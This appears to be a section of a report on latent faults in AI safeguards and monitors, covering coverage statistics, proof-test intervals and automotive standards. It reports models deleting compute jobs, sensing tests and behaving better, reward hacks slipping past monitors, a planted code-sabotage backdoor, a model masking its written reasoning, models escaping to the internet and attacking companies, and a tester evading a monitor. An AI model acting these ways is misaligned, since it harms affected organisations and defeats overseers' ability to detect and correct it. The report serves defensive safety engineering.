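If a safeguard catches 4 out of 5 test cases, its true coverage could be anywhere between 28% and 99%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90% of cases like those in the test, staff would need 29 cases without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99%, they would need 299.

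Real incidents also showed that the later steps can fail. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

Staff should therefore measure coverage at every step of detection, from the share of transcripts the monitor examines to the share of flags that reach a researcher.

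Coverage also depends on which bad cases the testers choose. Anthropic's training monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks in one test, but the misses were concentrated in a few kinds of shortcut, and the same monitor would probably miss most of them again on a second run. Coverage varied much more in tests of the monitors for internal use. The current version of one monitor caught every bad transcript in an artificially generated set. It caught almost none when a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the most effective attack found in a three-week exercise. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates coverage and resistance to attack separately, which avoids averaging two very different results into one figure.

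### Checking whether an input is familiar

An automatic diagnostic can also check a learned component while it runs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulate a line of automated vehicles that follow a human driver and read speed-limit signs. A tool called SafeML measures how far each camera image differs from the training images in red, green and blue separately, and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. If the probability is below 1% for any colour, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

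This turns some undetected faults into detected ones and gives the system a defined response. It also produces false alarms. If the three colour checks were independent, about 3% of ordinary images would fail at least one.

The check flags unfamiliar images, but the model may read some of those correctly, and it can misread a sign in an image that closely resembles its training data. Poisoned data are even harder to catch, because the poisoned examples are part of the training set that defines what counts as familiar.

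### Where the comparison with machinery breaks down

The formula λτ/2 for a part's average unavailability assumes that the part fails at a constant rate. But a software filter stops working when somebody changes a setting, adds a platform or replaces a model, or it may never have worked at all. If a change breaks the filter the day after a monthly test, the fault can stay hidden until the next one. Developers should therefore test after every change as well as at regular intervals.

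Updates also make earlier results less useful. A valve is still the same a month after its proof test, but Anthropic regularly adjusts the filters in the second stage of its monitoring and does not measure how each change affects the share of bad cases they catch. The result of 4 out of 5 applies only to the version that staff tested. After an update, the exposure time starts again from the last test, even if the update was meant to improve the filters.

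Unlike a valve, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

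Anthropic measured the effect by suppressing the internal signals associated with that suspicion. Some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the tests remain useful. However, Anthropic did not use the technique in its most realistic tests, and it has no direct evidence that the technique would expose every fault that stays hidden during testing.

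Observing real use avoids the problem, and outside reviewers give it considerable weight. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6's own misconduct was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. However, real use reveals only faults whose triggers have occurred and whose effects somebody has noticed.

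An experiment with a planted fault shows why developers need both audits and monitoring. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into computer code, but only under conditions that did not arise in its normal tests. The team that audited the model found nothing wrong, although audits had caught the planted faults in all three earlier exercises. The system that monitors models in use did detect the harmful behaviour. Having both checks was useful because they did not both miss the same fault. One experiment can't show how often that would be true, and staff had designed the fault themselves.

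Some faults stay hidden because no test for them exists yet. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as a warning of problems. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability came later.

The organisations around a model can also share faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which models reached the open internet during evaluations and, in some cases, attacked real companies' systems. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, so treating them as independent model failures would have missed the shared cause. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

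Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components gives a false sense of control, partly because the figures assume proper maintenance, which risk models seldom include. They also argue that a model's good test scores do not establish that the whole system is safe. On the contractor platforms, for example, a filter with excellent scores provided no protection while it was switched off. But their objections are weaker against exposure times and proof tests, which engineers use because they can't assume that a part still works.

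### What the standards ask for

The latent-fault metric in ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, is calculated from failure rates. A fault that a model has learned is systematic and has no comparable rate, so a manufacturer can't include it in the metric.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and takes a broader approach, covering training data, safety analysis, testing and measures during operation. It calls for the manufacturer to combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough. Proof tests of a safeguard and records of its coverage would fit into such an argument. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, covers measuring the uncertainty of machine-learning systems and, according to Arshadizadeh and colleagues, cites SafeML.

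A developer can set a test interval without knowing how often the filters fail by deciding how many unprotected exchanges would be acceptable. The contractor platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. If the limit were a million, staff would have to test the filters at least every two and a half days.
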